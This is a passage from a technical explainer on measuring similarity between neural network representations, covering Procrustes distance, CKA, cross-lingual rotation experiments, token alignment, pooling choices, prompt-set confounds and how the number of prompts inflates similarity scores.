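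The best orthogonal map may include a reflection, as ten Berge (2006) notes in *The Rigid Orthogonal Procrustes Rotation Problem*. Someone comparing physical shapes may want to forbid reflections, since they can match a left hand to a right hand. For hidden states, there is good reason to allow them. The order of a network's units is arbitrary, and Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that reordering the units can require a reflection. For example, swapping two coordinates is a reflection.

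Whether we allow reflections rarely matters much. If UVᵀ contains a reflection, we can get the best pure rotation by reversing the sign of the direction with the smallest singular value. That lowers the sum of singular values by twice the smallest one, which is usually tiny in a space with hundreds of dimensions. When the centered prompts span fewer dimensions than the hidden space has, the smallest singular value is zero, so forbidding reflections doesn't lower the sum.

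### Procrustes distance as a metric

The square root of the residual is the Procrustes distance, which is 2 for X and Z. This distance depends on overall scale, so doubling every entry in both tables doubles it. The angle whose cosine is the Procrustes similarity does not depend on scale, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains. For X and Z, the angle is about 37 degrees.

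*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) proves that the distance and the angle are both metrics. Each is zero only when an orthogonal map carries one centered table exactly onto the other, after rescaling in the case of the angle. Each is also the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, so two models that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

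The triangle inequality for three tables X, W and Y follows from combining two rotations. The first best fits Y to W, and the second best fits W to X. Applying the first and then the second to Y is also an orthogonal map, but it may not be the one that best fits Y to X. The Procrustes distance between X and Y is therefore at most the distance between X and the twice-rotated Y. By the ordinary triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from X to the rotated W plus the distance from the rotated W to the twice-rotated Y. The first of these is the Procrustes distance between X and W. The second is the Procrustes distance between W and Y, because applying the same rotation to W and the once-rotated Y leaves the distance between them unchanged.

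The proof requires maps that preserve distances and can be combined, and symmetry requires maps that can be undone. Orthogonal maps have all three properties. Linear regression can fit maps that lack them, so predicting Y from X generally gives a different error from predicting X from Y.

Using 1 minus the similarity as a distance breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose one model separates only prompts 1 and 2, a second separates only prompts 3 and 4, and a third separates both pairs equally, along perpendicular directions. The third model has a Procrustes similarity of 0.71 to each of the others, which have a similarity of 0 to one another. One minus the similarity puts the first two models at a distance of 1, but each is only 0.29 from the third, and those two distances add up to 0.58. The angles, which are the arccosines of the similarities, are 45, 45 and 90 degrees and satisfy the inequality.

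Williams and colleagues checked how often this happens in real data. With 1 minus the similarity, they found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks. Grouping the brain regions by similarity also gave a somewhat different tree than grouping them by angle. The choice doesn't matter when comparing two models, since the similarity and the angle carry the same information, but the angle seems safer for clustering dozens of models.

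### Models of different widths

A rotation matrix is square, so it can't map 1,280 coordinates to 4,096. Researchers usually either add columns of zeros to the narrower table or reduce both tables to the same number of principal components.

Zero-padding leaves every distance between prompts unchanged, so it discards nothing. The rotation then places model A's hidden states in a subspace of model B's space with at most 1,280 dimensions. Any variance that B has outside that subspace stays in the residual and lowers the score. Harvey and colleagues show that padding is unnecessary in practice, because the formula for Procrustes similarity gives the same result using the singular values of the unpadded 1,280 by 4,096 matrix XᵀY. They also prove that the Procrustes distance and the angle remain metrics when the widths differ.

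Compressing the wider model into the narrower one instead, and ignoring whatever does not fit, is a harder problem. The map from 4,096 to 1,280 coordinates no longer preserves the norm, so ‖YQ‖² depends on Q and the first step of the derivation above fails. According to the encyclopedia article *Orthogonal Procrustes problem*, no closed-form solution is known.

Reduction to principal components keeps each model's k directions of greatest variance and discards the rest, whether or not the model uses them. For example, we can compare X with a second model, which has width one and hidden states 1, −1, 0 and 0 for the four prompts. The second model separates prompts 1 and 2, as X does, but gives prompts 3 and 4 the same hidden state. With zero-padding, the similarity is 4/√(10 × 2), or 0.89. Reducing X to its first principal component instead removes the direction that separates prompts 3 and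 4, and the similarity rises to 1.00.

The inflation comes from dividing by the norm of the reduced table. Dividing by the norm of the original X gives 0.89 again, because the discarded variance then counts as a mismatch. Principal components are still useful when the tables are very wide or the weakest directions are mostly noise. Williams and colleagues summarized each brain region with 100 components. A score computed from principal components is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports k and the share of variance kept for each model.

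### Why the scores are 0.80 and 0.47

CKA gave X and Z a score of 0.47, far below the Procrustes similarity of 0.80. The two measures ignore the same changes to the hidden states, namely shifts, uniform scaling, rotations and reflections, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes. Both also start from the singular values of XᵀY:

CKA = Σᵢσᵢ² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Procrustes similarity = Σᵢσᵢ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

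In its feature form, CKA squares the singular values before adding them. For the four prompts, CKA is (16 + 16)/68, or about 0.47, and Procrustes similarity is (4 + 4)/10, or 0.8.

The different denominators matter as much as the squares. ‖X‖² is the sum of the variances along all directions, up to a constant, while ‖XᵀX‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, which the largest variances dominate. If a shared direction has a tenth of the variance of another in both models, it has a tenth of the weight in Procrustes similarity and a hundredth in CKA. X and Z have the same directions but differ in which one has the large variance, and this difference lowers CKA more than Procrustes similarity.

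CKA can also be the higher of the two scores, as in the last row of the next table. There, the models share one direction of variance 100, and each has 100 further directions of variance 1 that are uncorrelated between the models.

| Comparison | Procrustes similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| X and Z | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| X and the model of width one | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| One strong shared direction, 100 weak unrelated ones | 0.50 | 0.99 |

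In the third comparison, half of each model's variance has no counterpart in the other, so Procrustes similarity is 0.50. The weak directions barely affect CKA, even though together they hold as much variance as the strong one.

Harvey and colleagues derived bounds on how far apart the two scores can be. If the centered tables have ranks r₁ and r₂, the squared Procrustes similarity is at least CKA/√(r₁r₂) and at most CKA times the smaller rank. When both ranks are 1, the squared similarity equals CKA. With 500 prompts and ranks of 499, the bounds allow any Procrustes similarity from 0.03 to 1 for a CKA of 0.47. In their simulations with random matrices, the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three. They do not claim that either measure is better in general.

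They also found that Procrustes similarity can be computed without fitting a rotation. If K and L are the centered Gram matrices, the sum of the singular values of XᵀY equals the trace of (K^½ L K^½)^½, where the exponent ½ denotes the matrix square root. For X and Z, the matrix inside the outer root has two non-zero eigenvalues, both equal to 16, and their square roots add up to 8, as before. Procrustes similarity therefore depends only on how each model arranges the prompts, just as CKA does. Both scores can be computed from K and L, so fitting Q is worthwhile only when the map itself is of interest.

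### Rotation against freer maps

An orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect the space. A general linear map can also stretch and shear it, and a small neural network can bend it. Csiszárik and colleagues treat the rotation and the linear map as two versions of one least-squares problem, each with a closed-form solution. On the data used for fitting, the best linear map always does at least as well as the best rotation. For X and Z, a linear map that halves the first column and doubles the second fits perfectly, whereas the best rotation leaves a residual of 4. Whether the extra freedom helps on held-out prompts has to be tested.

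Zhou and colleagues tested this with Goldfish models, small language models each trained on text in one language. They used nine languages, including English, Russian, Hindi and Japanese. All nine models have the same architecture, with 125 million parameters and a width of 768, but they share no vocabulary, weights or training text. To check that the corpora were monolingual, the researchers ran a language classifier on 5,000 lines from each. It labeled at most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora as English.

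For each of the 36 pairs among nine languages, the researchers collected about 5,000 sentences with their translations and pooled each sentence's hidden states into one vector per layer. They fitted a rotation, an affine map and a neural network in both directions on 80% of the sentences, minimizing squared error, and tested them on the other 20%. The affine map is a general linear map plus an offset, with a penalty on large weights. The neural network has one hidden layer of 768 units. The three maps differ in flexibility. By a simple count, the rotation has about 295,000 free parameters, the affine map 591,000 and the network 1.2 million.

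For the retrieval test, the researchers mapped each held-out sentence into the other model's space and found the vector there with the highest cosine similarity to the result. The map succeeded if that vector belonged to the sentence's translation. The table gives averages for the final layer.

| Map | Retrieval among held-out sentences | Retrieval among all sentences | Squared error | CKA after mapping |
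|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 | 0.713 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 | 0.760 |

Before any mapping, retrieval is close to chance, as expected for two unrelated coordinate systems. A single rotation retrieves the correct translation for almost nine in ten sentences. Of the three maps, the rotation has the best retrieval but the worst squared error. For every one of the 36 pairs, it has better retrieval among all sentences than the affine map, but higher squared error.

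CKA is 0.713 both before and after the rotation because the rotation does not change the Gram matrix. The score was just as high when retrieval failed completely. A researcher can therefore use CKA to tell that two arrangements are similar, but not to check whether a particular rotation is correct. The freer maps raise CKA because they reshape the source arrangement to resemble the target. For example, the perfect linear fit from X to Z raises it from 0.47 to 1.

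The two orderings can both hold because squared error depends on distance from the correct vector, while retrieval by cosine depends on which candidate is closest in direction. Suppose the correct translation has the vector (2, 1) and a different sentence has (1, 2). One map sends the source sentence to (3, 2), with a squared error of 2, and a search by cosine returns the correct translation. Another map sends it to (1, 1.5), with a smaller squared error of 1.25, but the search returns the wrong sentence because (1, 1.5) is closer in direction to (1, 2).

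A least-squares linear map systematically distorts the angles between sentences because it shrinks each direction by a different factor, depending on how strongly the source and target correlate there. Suppose that in one direction the rotated source and the target both have variance 1 and a correlation of r. The rotation must keep the source's full spread, so the average squared error is 2 − 2r. A free linear map can multiply the source by r, which reduces the error to 1 − r². At r = 0.9 the errors are 0.20 and 0.19, so there is little to gain. At r = 0.2 they are 1.60 and 0.96, and the linear map reaches the lower error by shrinking that direction to a fifth of its size.

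Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that this distortion causes the worse retrieval. This is plausible, but the results are not enough to confirm it. Shrinking an unreliable direction could also help retrieval by reducing the influence of its noise on the cosine. Part of the difference in squared error may come from the offset, which the affine map includes and their formula for the rotation does not.

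They also measured the residual, the difference between the rotated table and the target. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic at a middle layer, the residual's norm was 0.79 to 0.93 times the target's, although retrieval at that layer was above 90%. If both tables had equal norms, this would correspond to a Procrustes similarity of roughly 0.57 to 0.69. The error was spread over many directions, with about 70 to 90 needed to account for half of it, and at least 68% of it lay outside the target's 50 strongest directions.

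Zhou and colleagues conclude that the mismatch lies mostly where the target has little variance, and that it has no concentrated structure for a freer map to correct. The first claim seems a little strong, because 90% of the target's variance is spread over some 160 to 200 directions, so much of what lies outside the top 50 is still in use. The second claim explains why a simple correction along a few directions would not help, but the affine map did cut the squared error by more than a third. It could have done so through small adjustments to many weakly matched directions.

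Earlier work on word vectors, which assign each word a single fixed vector, also favored rotations. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues used a linear map to carry word vectors from one language to another, and in 2015 Xing and colleagues required the map to be orthogonal. In later studies, according to Zhou and colleagues, orthogonal maps usually found translations more reliably than unconstrained linear ones.

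Outside translation, the rotation is not always more accurate than an unconstrained linear map. In the joined image networks of Csiszárik and colleagues, it only matched the linear map's accuracy on the later layers.

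## How prompts, token positions and pooling are chosen

In the examples so far, each row of X and Y held one hidden state for one prompt. But a prompt of 40 tokens produces 40 hidden states after every layer, so the researcher has to choose which of them, or which average of them, to use as the row.

### Matching rows when the tokenizers differ

Most current language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. For two models given the same text, the natural rule is to pair hidden states for which both models have processed exactly the same characters.

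Counting tokens does not match up positions between models, because each model has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the example of "1989", which may be one token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in another, so that the token numbers no longer correspond from that point on.

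| Model | Tokens of "in 1989 the" | Characters read after each token |
|---|---|---|
| A | "in", " 1989", " the" | 2, 7, 11 |
| B | "in", " 198", "9", " the" | 2, 6, 7, 11 |

Both models have tokens that end after 2, 7 and 11 characters, so this text gives three matched rows. We leave out Model B's hidden state after "198" because Model A has no token that ends there.

Jiralerspong and Bricken find these stopping points by comparing decoded text. Their algorithm takes one token from each model and, if the two strings differ, extends the shorter one until they match. It then keeps the hidden state of the last token from each model. On 1,000 text samples, it succeeded more than 99% of the time for both pairs of models tested. *CSD* (2026), a method for training one model on the predictions of another, uses the character positions that the tokenizers report and advances whichever sequence has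 the earlier end point.

*SharedSAE* (2026) extends the text-matching algorithm to four models and keeps a row only when all four have reached the same point in the text. Matching failures included five Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word and a Lao name. Some tokenizers split a single character in these scripts across several tokens, and an incomplete character decodes to a placeholder that matches nothing. A multilingual prompt set can therefore lose more rows in some scripts than in others.

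Models of different languages read different text, so Zhou and colleagues matched each sentence with its translation. For a finer comparison, they also used an automatic aligner to pair individual words. Word order differs between languages, so an English and a German model may reach a pair of translated words after reading different parts of the sentence, which makes the word-level match looser.

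### Four pooling rules

Pooling combines the hidden states of several tokens into one row. The table shows each token's weight under common pooling rules for a four-token prompt.

| Rule | Weights | Rows per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Position-weighted mean | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1 |
| Aligned words | Equal within each word | One per aligned word |

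Only the last token's hidden state can contain information from the whole prompt, but it also depends heavily on how the prompt ends. The mean over tokens is less sensitive to the ending, but it gives the first few tokens, which have little context, as much weight as the last few. The position-weighted mean is a compromise that weights each token in proportion to its position.

Zhou and colleagues computed CKA under three of these rules, each time using the same monolingual Goldfish models described earlier and the same sentences from FLORES, a collection of parallel translations. For the shuffled baseline, they kept one language's rows in order and reordered the other's at random, using the same new order at every layer. The table gives last-layer averages over 36 language pairs.

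| Pooling | Matched | Shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Aligned words | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Position-weighted mean | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

For the same models, the matched score rises from 0.38 with aligned words to 0.78 with position-weighted pooling. On three other collections of parallel sentences, each rule gave nearly the same result as on FLORES, with matched scores at most 0.05 lower. Scores as different as 0.38 and 0.78 may therefore reflect the same degree of similarity, so scores can be compared only if they come from the same pooling rule.

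Subtracting the shuffled baseline does not solve the problem, since the differences still range from 0.35 to 0.61. Dividing by it would reverse the order, because the matched score is about 13 times the baseline for aligned words and less than 5 times for the other two rules. The scores probably differ partly because averaging over a sentence cancels much of what is specific to single words, such as their grammatical role, and leaves the sentence's topic, on which the two models agree more. The lower baseline for aligned words may also come from their larger number of rows.

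### Chat templates, padding and the first token

Input to models trained for conversation is normally formatted with a chat template, which surrounds the user's text with markers and sometimes adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes first. Templates differ between developers, and models without conversational training usually have none. The two models therefore receive different text if we apply each model's own template, but leaving the templates out gives conversational models input unlike what they normally receive. Neither option is clearly better, so researchers should report which one they used.

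One can measure how much the template matters by running a single model with and without it. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) similarly uses CKA to compare one model's hidden states under different system prompts with the same user text. If such a comparison gives a score well below 1, the template will probably affect comparisons between models too.

Templates also change which token comes last, usually to a marker that opens the model's reply and is the same for every prompt. This makes the comparison meaningless at the embedding layer, before any transformer layer has run, but causes no difficulty in later layers, where the hidden state has gathered information from the rest of the prompt. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, used the last token and found a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, which they attribute to the models' different vocabularies. The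 identical last token seems a likelier cause. The model looks up the same vector for it each time, so all rows of X are identical and centering turns them into zeros. CKA is then zero divided by zero, which many programs return as 0.

Mistakes with padding are easy to overlook. To process prompts of different lengths in one batch, programs add meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones. A mean over token positions has to exclude these tokens. If the padding comes after the text, taking the final position returns the hidden state of a padding token for every prompt except the longest in the batch.

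The start marker that many tokenizers put before each text can also distort comparisons of mean-pooled representations. Its hidden state is the same for every prompt, because no other token comes before it, and is often very large. Let b be this constant vector. In a mean over n tokens it contributes b/n, which is b/10 for a prompt of 10 tokens and b/20 for one of 20. Centering doesn't fully remove these contributions because they differ between rows, so the pooled rows vary with prompt length along the direction of b. If this happens in both models, their similarity scores will be higher for a reason unrelated to what the prompts mean. The position-weighted mean reduces the contributions to b/55 and b/210. Dropping the start marker from the average removes them completely, and last-token pooling never includes them.

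### Tokens as rows

Researchers can also skip pooling and make every token a row. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which studies how language models learn grammars, does this for every token in its evaluation texts. With 500 prompts of 40 tokens each, the table has 20,000 rows instead of 500.

But those 20,000 rows count as fewer independent observations, because neighboring tokens share nearly all their context and so tend to have similar hidden states. A standard formula from survey sampling roughly estimates the loss. If n observations come in groups of m, and any two in a group have correlation r, they are worth about n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With m = 40 and r = 0.2, the 20,000 tokens are worth about 2,300. The formula is for the average of a single quantity, so it is only a guide for CKA, where the correlation differs between directions.

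This dependence affects shuffling tests, which compare the matched score with scores from many random reorderings. The test is valid only if every reordering is as likely as the true order when the models have nothing in common. This assumption is reasonable for independently chosen prompts but not for tokens. Shuffling tokens one by one breaks up the groups of dependent tokens, so the shuffled scores vary too little and a small chance agreement looks significant.

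Shuffling single tokens can also make similarity due to position look like similarity due to content. Suppose each model has one strong direction that tracks how far a token is from the start of its prompt, and the models share nothing else. The matched CKA is high, and shuffling the tokens individually brings it close to zero, just as it would if the models represented content similarly. If we instead shuffle whole prompts and keep the order of tokens inside each, CKA stays high, which shows that position accounts for the similarity. This requires prompts with the same number of matched tokens, which we can get by cutting them to a common length.

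The aligned-word result of Zhou and colleagues may have this problem. If they reordered individual words rather than whole sentences, the baseline of 0.03 is too low, and part of the 0.35 difference comes from words in the same sentence resembling one another.

### Topics in the prompt set

CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and the researcher partly decides which directions those are by choosing the prompts. If half the prompts are recipes and half are computer programs, the strongest direction in almost any competent language model will separate the two. In an example in the previous section, two models shared one strong direction, their 100 weak directions were unrelated, and their CKA was 0.99. If the strong direction separates recipes from programs, CKA could be 0.99 even if the two models represent completely different sets of recipes as similar. On recipes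 alone, CKA would be close to zero, given enough prompts.

Shuffling only within topics, so that each recipe is paired with another recipe, tests whether the agreement comes from topics. If it does, the score hardly changes. An ordinary shuffled baseline can't show this because it mixes the topics too, which makes its score fall far below 0.99.

*Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) makes this argument for vision models. It reports that when the images span many categories, agreement on the categories dominates CKA. The lowest-capacity models aligned most closely, which the paper attributes to their limited room for representing anything beyond the categories. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the broad categories and exposed disagreement between architectures.

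A larger study, also of vision models, supports part of this argument. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 models on 23 image datasets. The CKA between two models often changed from one dataset to another, especially for pairs with middling scores. The ranking of pairs was steadier. The correlation between two datasets' scores averaged 0.756, so one dataset's scores predict a little over half the variance in another's. Scores from aircraft images and medical images agreed poorly with those from most other datasets.

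*Dogs aren't Cars* also concludes that CKA on many categories mostly measures whether two models are good at the same task. Ciernik and colleagues found evidence against this on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. Many pairs of accurate models had low CKA, and a pair's similarity was only weakly related to the difference in their accuracy. The relation was strong on datasets with a single kind of object. It seems safe to conclude that the choice of images can hide disagreement between models, but not that CKA on a varied set mostly measures competence.

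Usama and Chang ran the closest test on language models. They gave 14 models 800 problems, 200 each from four benchmarks, and grouped the problems by how many models solved them. Average CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems, which at most 4 models solved, and 0.830 on the easy ones, which at least 10 solved. This ordering held under three prompt formats. However, the groups may contain different proportions of the four benchmarks, so some of the difference could come from topic rather than difficulty.

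The results within each benchmark avoid that objection. Hard problems scored higher by 0.110 on science questions and by 0.084 on questions about common misconceptions, with almost no difference on everyday situations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the order reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic leaves successful models few ways to differ, but they proposed this after seeing the results and have not tested it. Each group within a benchmark contains at most 200 problems, which is few compared with the width of the hidden states, so the exact values are unreliable. Still, the same models scored differently on easy and hard problems from the same benchmark, and the direction of the difference depended on the benchmark.

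*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 language models on four prompt sets, again using the last token. Scores from GSM8K and from WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, agreed less with each other than scores from other sets did. So the choice of prompts affects similarity scores for language models too, although neither study keeps the broad subject fixed and varies only the fine distinctions, as the dog-breed comparison does. Testing language models on, say, 1,000 questions about a single branch of law would be informative.

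### Prompt length and other surface features

Two models' representations can also look similar because both depend on something superficial, such as prompt length. Mitra and Kumar (2026) show in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* how averaging over tokens creates a dependence on length. They write each token's hidden state as μ + σε, where μ is a vector common to all tokens and ε is random noise. Averaging over n tokens leaves μ unchanged but shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the mean vectors of longer texts lie closer to μ and point in more similar directions.

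Their formula for the expected cosine between two such means gives about 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens when the width is 4,096, μ has length 10 and σ = 1. If the second text has 333 tokens, the expected cosine rises to about 0.79, although both texts are pure noise apart from μ.

Mitra and Kumar then compared hidden states within single models for the same program written in several programming languages. Earlier work had concluded from cosine similarities between mean-pooled hidden states that code models represent other languages in a Python-like way. In four code models, the ratio of token counts explained 52% to 75% of the variance in this closeness to Python. In one of these models, using CKA instead of cosine similarity reduced the variance explained from 72% to 13% and reversed the direction of the relation.

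They recommend CKA as a measure that length does not affect, but the experiment doesn't establish this for pooled hidden states. When they switched to CKA, they also stopped averaging and used matched tokens as rows, so either change could have removed the effect of length. Their test on English and French text is even weaker evidence. It found no effect of length, but the average CKA was 0.9997, which left almost no room for the scores to vary. They also wrongly say that CKA is invariant to every invertible linear map.

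Prompt length can affect CKA scores when each row is a mean over tokens. Centering removes μ, but short prompts average over fewer tokens and so keep more noise, which makes both models place them farther from the center than long prompts. The shuffled baseline does not account for this, because a long sentence usually has a long translation, and shuffling destroys the match in length as well as the match in meaning. The difference between matched and shuffled scores can therefore reflect length too, although Zhou and colleagues argue that it isolates the sentences' shared meaning.

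Length probably explains only a small part of their result. The fitted rotation matched almost nine in ten held-out sentences to the correct translation, and length alone could not identify one sentence among so many. A stricter baseline would swap only sentences of similar length.

### Correcting for similarity already present in the inputs

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats length, topic and similar features as one problem. If two inputs are already alike, almost any network will give them similar hidden states, at least in its early layers. Two networks then look similar because they received the same inputs, even if they learned nothing in common.

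Their correction works on the Gram matrices K and L. It starts from a third table, K₀, which holds the inner products between the inputs themselves. The steps are:

1. Find the number α that makes K − αK₀ as small as possible in Frobenius norm. This is the inner product of K₀ with K, divided by the inner product of K₀ with itself.
2. Subtract αK₀ from K, and do the same for L with its own α.
3. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the two results, because a Gram matrix can't have them.
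4. Compute CKA from the corrected tables.

One test of the correction used the first layer of image networks and 20 images. Two networks whose weights had been scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned one. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, the expected order. A larger test measured how often a pair of trained networks scored clearly above pairs of random ones. Averaged over all parts of the network, this happened for 24% of pairs with ordinary CKA and 50% with the corrected version. In the deeper parts, neither version could distinguish trained pairs from random ones.

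Language models show a similar pattern before any correction. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. They attribute the random models' high score to their shared architecture, but similarity between the prompts could also contribute.

An image is already a list of numbers, but a prompt has no single natural K₀, so applying the correction to text requires choosing one. It could be based on the words that prompts share, their lengths, or the hidden states of a simpler model. The result can depend entirely on this choice, as shown by the four-prompt tables X and Z, whose CKA is 0.47 without correction.

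| Inputs for the four prompts | Corrected CKA of X and Z |
|---|---|
| (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) | 0 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 1 |

With the first set of inputs, the correction leaves X separating only prompts 1 and 2 and Z separating only prompts 3 and 4, so they have nothing in common. The second set separates only prompts 1 and 2. Subtracting that separation leaves both models with the separation of prompts 3 and 4, on which they agree perfectly.

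The correction can also remove agreement that the models learned. Two prompts about tax law share words because they share a subject. If both models represent that subject, a K₀ built from shared words will subtract part of the resulting agreement. So it seems best to report the corrected score next to the ordinary one and to say exactly how K₀ was built.

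## How the number of prompts changes the score

Even a well-chosen set of prompts gives misleading scores if it is too small. Two models of width 4,096 whose representations have nothing in common can have a CKA of 0.89 on 500 prompts, and their Procrustes similarity can be even higher.

### The CKA of two unrelated clouds

Suppose every entry of X and Y is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each model's hidden states then form an isotropic Gaussian cloud, with the same spread in every direction. The two clouds are unrelated, so a similarity measure should give them a score near zero.

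The Gram matrices K and L show why CKA does not. A diagonal entry of K is the inner product of a hidden state with itself. It is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products with random signs, so it averages zero and has a typical size of √d. The same is true of L. When we multiply K and L entry by entry, the n diagonal positions contribute about d² each, while the off-diagonal products are negative as often as positive and nearly cancel. The inner product of K and L is therefore about nd². The inner product of K with itself contains the same nd², plus about n² squared off-diagonal entries that average d. This gives

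CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

The score is high because every prompt is similar to itself in both models, which is true whatever the models have learned.

The feature form of CKA gives the same result and takes centering into account. Each of the d² entries of YᵀX has an expected square of n − 1, so the expected numerator is d²(n − 1). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves an equivalent statement and uses it to explain why wider models look more alike. The expected values of ‖XᵀX‖² and ‖YᵀY‖² are both d(n − 1)(n + d), so the ratio is again d/(n + d). This is a ratio of averages rather than an average ratio, but the two are almost equal for large tables.

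For two unrelated models of width d = 4,096, the baseline score is 0.89 with 500 prompts, 0.50 with 4,096 and 0.09 with 40,960. If the models have different widths d₁ and d₂, the baseline with n prompts is √[d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂))]. With 500 prompts and widths of 1,280 and 4,096, this is 0.80. Replacing the narrower model with an equally unrelated model of width 4,096 would raise the score to 0.89.

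The inflation remains when the models do have something in common. Suppose each coordinate of X has a correlation of r with the matching coordinate of Y, and all other pairs of coordinates are unrelated. The true CKA, meaning the value that the score approaches as n grows, is then r². Repeating the calculation gives an expected score of about

(n · r² + d · 1) / (n + d)

The score is a weighted average of the true CKA and 1. With 500 prompts and a width of 4,096, true values of 0.3 and 0.6 give scores of 0.92 and 0.96, so a large difference between two pairs of models almost disappears.

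### Effective dimension instead of width

Real hidden states usually have lower baselines than these because they are not isotropic. A few directions carry much of the variance. If we repeat the calculation for a Gaussian cloud whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues λᵢ, the width d is replaced by the effective dimension:

γ = (Σᵢλᵢ)² / Σᵢλᵢ²

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, explain γ as a soft count of eigenvalues. If 50 eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are zero, γ is 50. For a cloud of points with variance 100 in one direction and variance 1 in 100 others, γ is only about 4.

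The baseline score for two unrelated sets of hidden states with the same effective dimension γ is γ/(n + γ), where n is the number of prompts. With 500 prompts and an effective dimension of 50, the baseline is 0.09, even if the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates.

For real data, the average shuffled baseline can be computed without shuffling. If γ_X and γ_Y are the effective dimensions calculated from the centered tables themselves, the average CKA over all possible reorderings is exactly

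√(γ_X · γ_Y) / (n − 1)

For X and Z in the four-prompt example, both effective dimensions are 100/68, or 1.47, so the average shuffled score is 0.49. Their actual CKA is 0.47, which is no better than chance. Four prompts are too few to show similarity, because one in six reorderings gives a perfect score of 1.

The effective dimension calculated from a small table is too low, because n centered rows span at most n − 1 directions. For an isotropic cloud of width 4,096, the true effective dimension is 4,096, but the value calculated from 500 prompts is only about 445. Using 445 as γ in γ/(n + γ) would give a baseline of 0.47 instead of 0.89, so a value calculated from the table is suitable only for the shuffling formula.

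### Procrustes rotations fitted to noise

Procrustes similarity has a worse form of the same fault. When d far exceeds n, the hidden states in an isotropic cloud all have length close to √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. A rotation can therefore map one set of 500 such vectors almost exactly onto another, however the vectors are paired.

For large tables of noise, the expected similarity is about 1 − n/(4d) when n is at most d. When n is much larger than d, a theorem in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* implies a value of about 0.85√(d/n). The next table compares the two measures for unrelated isotropic clouds of width 4,096.

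| Prompts | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The Procrustes baseline falls more slowly than the CKA baseline because it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. It is still not near zero when there are ten times as many prompts as dimensions.

The overfitting is visible when the rotation is tested on held-out prompts. The squared distance that remains after the rotation is about 6% of the target's squared norm on the 500 prompts used for fitting, but about 200% on new prompts from the same two clouds, as it would be for a random rotation. To measure the overfitting, we fit the rotation and both means on one set of prompts, apply them to the other set, and compute the cosine between the rotated table and its target. For noise, this cosine is close to zero.

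When the models are similar, the held-out score tends to be too low, because the fitted rotation is not quite the best one for the whole population of prompts and is arbitrary along directions that the fitting prompts don't cover. The ordinary score tends to be too high. On average, the true Procrustes similarity lies between the two scores, and a wide gap between them means that we need more prompts.

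For their retrieval test, Zhou and colleagues used about 4,000 sentences to fit a rotation between models of width 768. Two unrelated isotropic clouds with the same number of points and dimensions would have a Procrustes similarity of about 0.36, so the fit on those sentences alone would be ambiguous. But the rotation also worked on held-out sentences, which overfitting can't explain.

### How fast the Procrustes error shrinks

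Williams and colleagues asked how many inputs are needed to estimate a shape distance accurately. *Estimating Shape Distances* partly answers this with two bounds on the error of the squared Procrustes distance per dimension. The upper bound guarantees that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error shrinks at least as fast as d/√n, where d is the width and n is the number of prompts. By that bound, doubling the width could require four times as many prompts for the same error. A constructed example shows that it can require at least twice as many. In both cases, halving the error takes four times as many prompts. These are worst cases, and models that are truly similar need fewer prompts.

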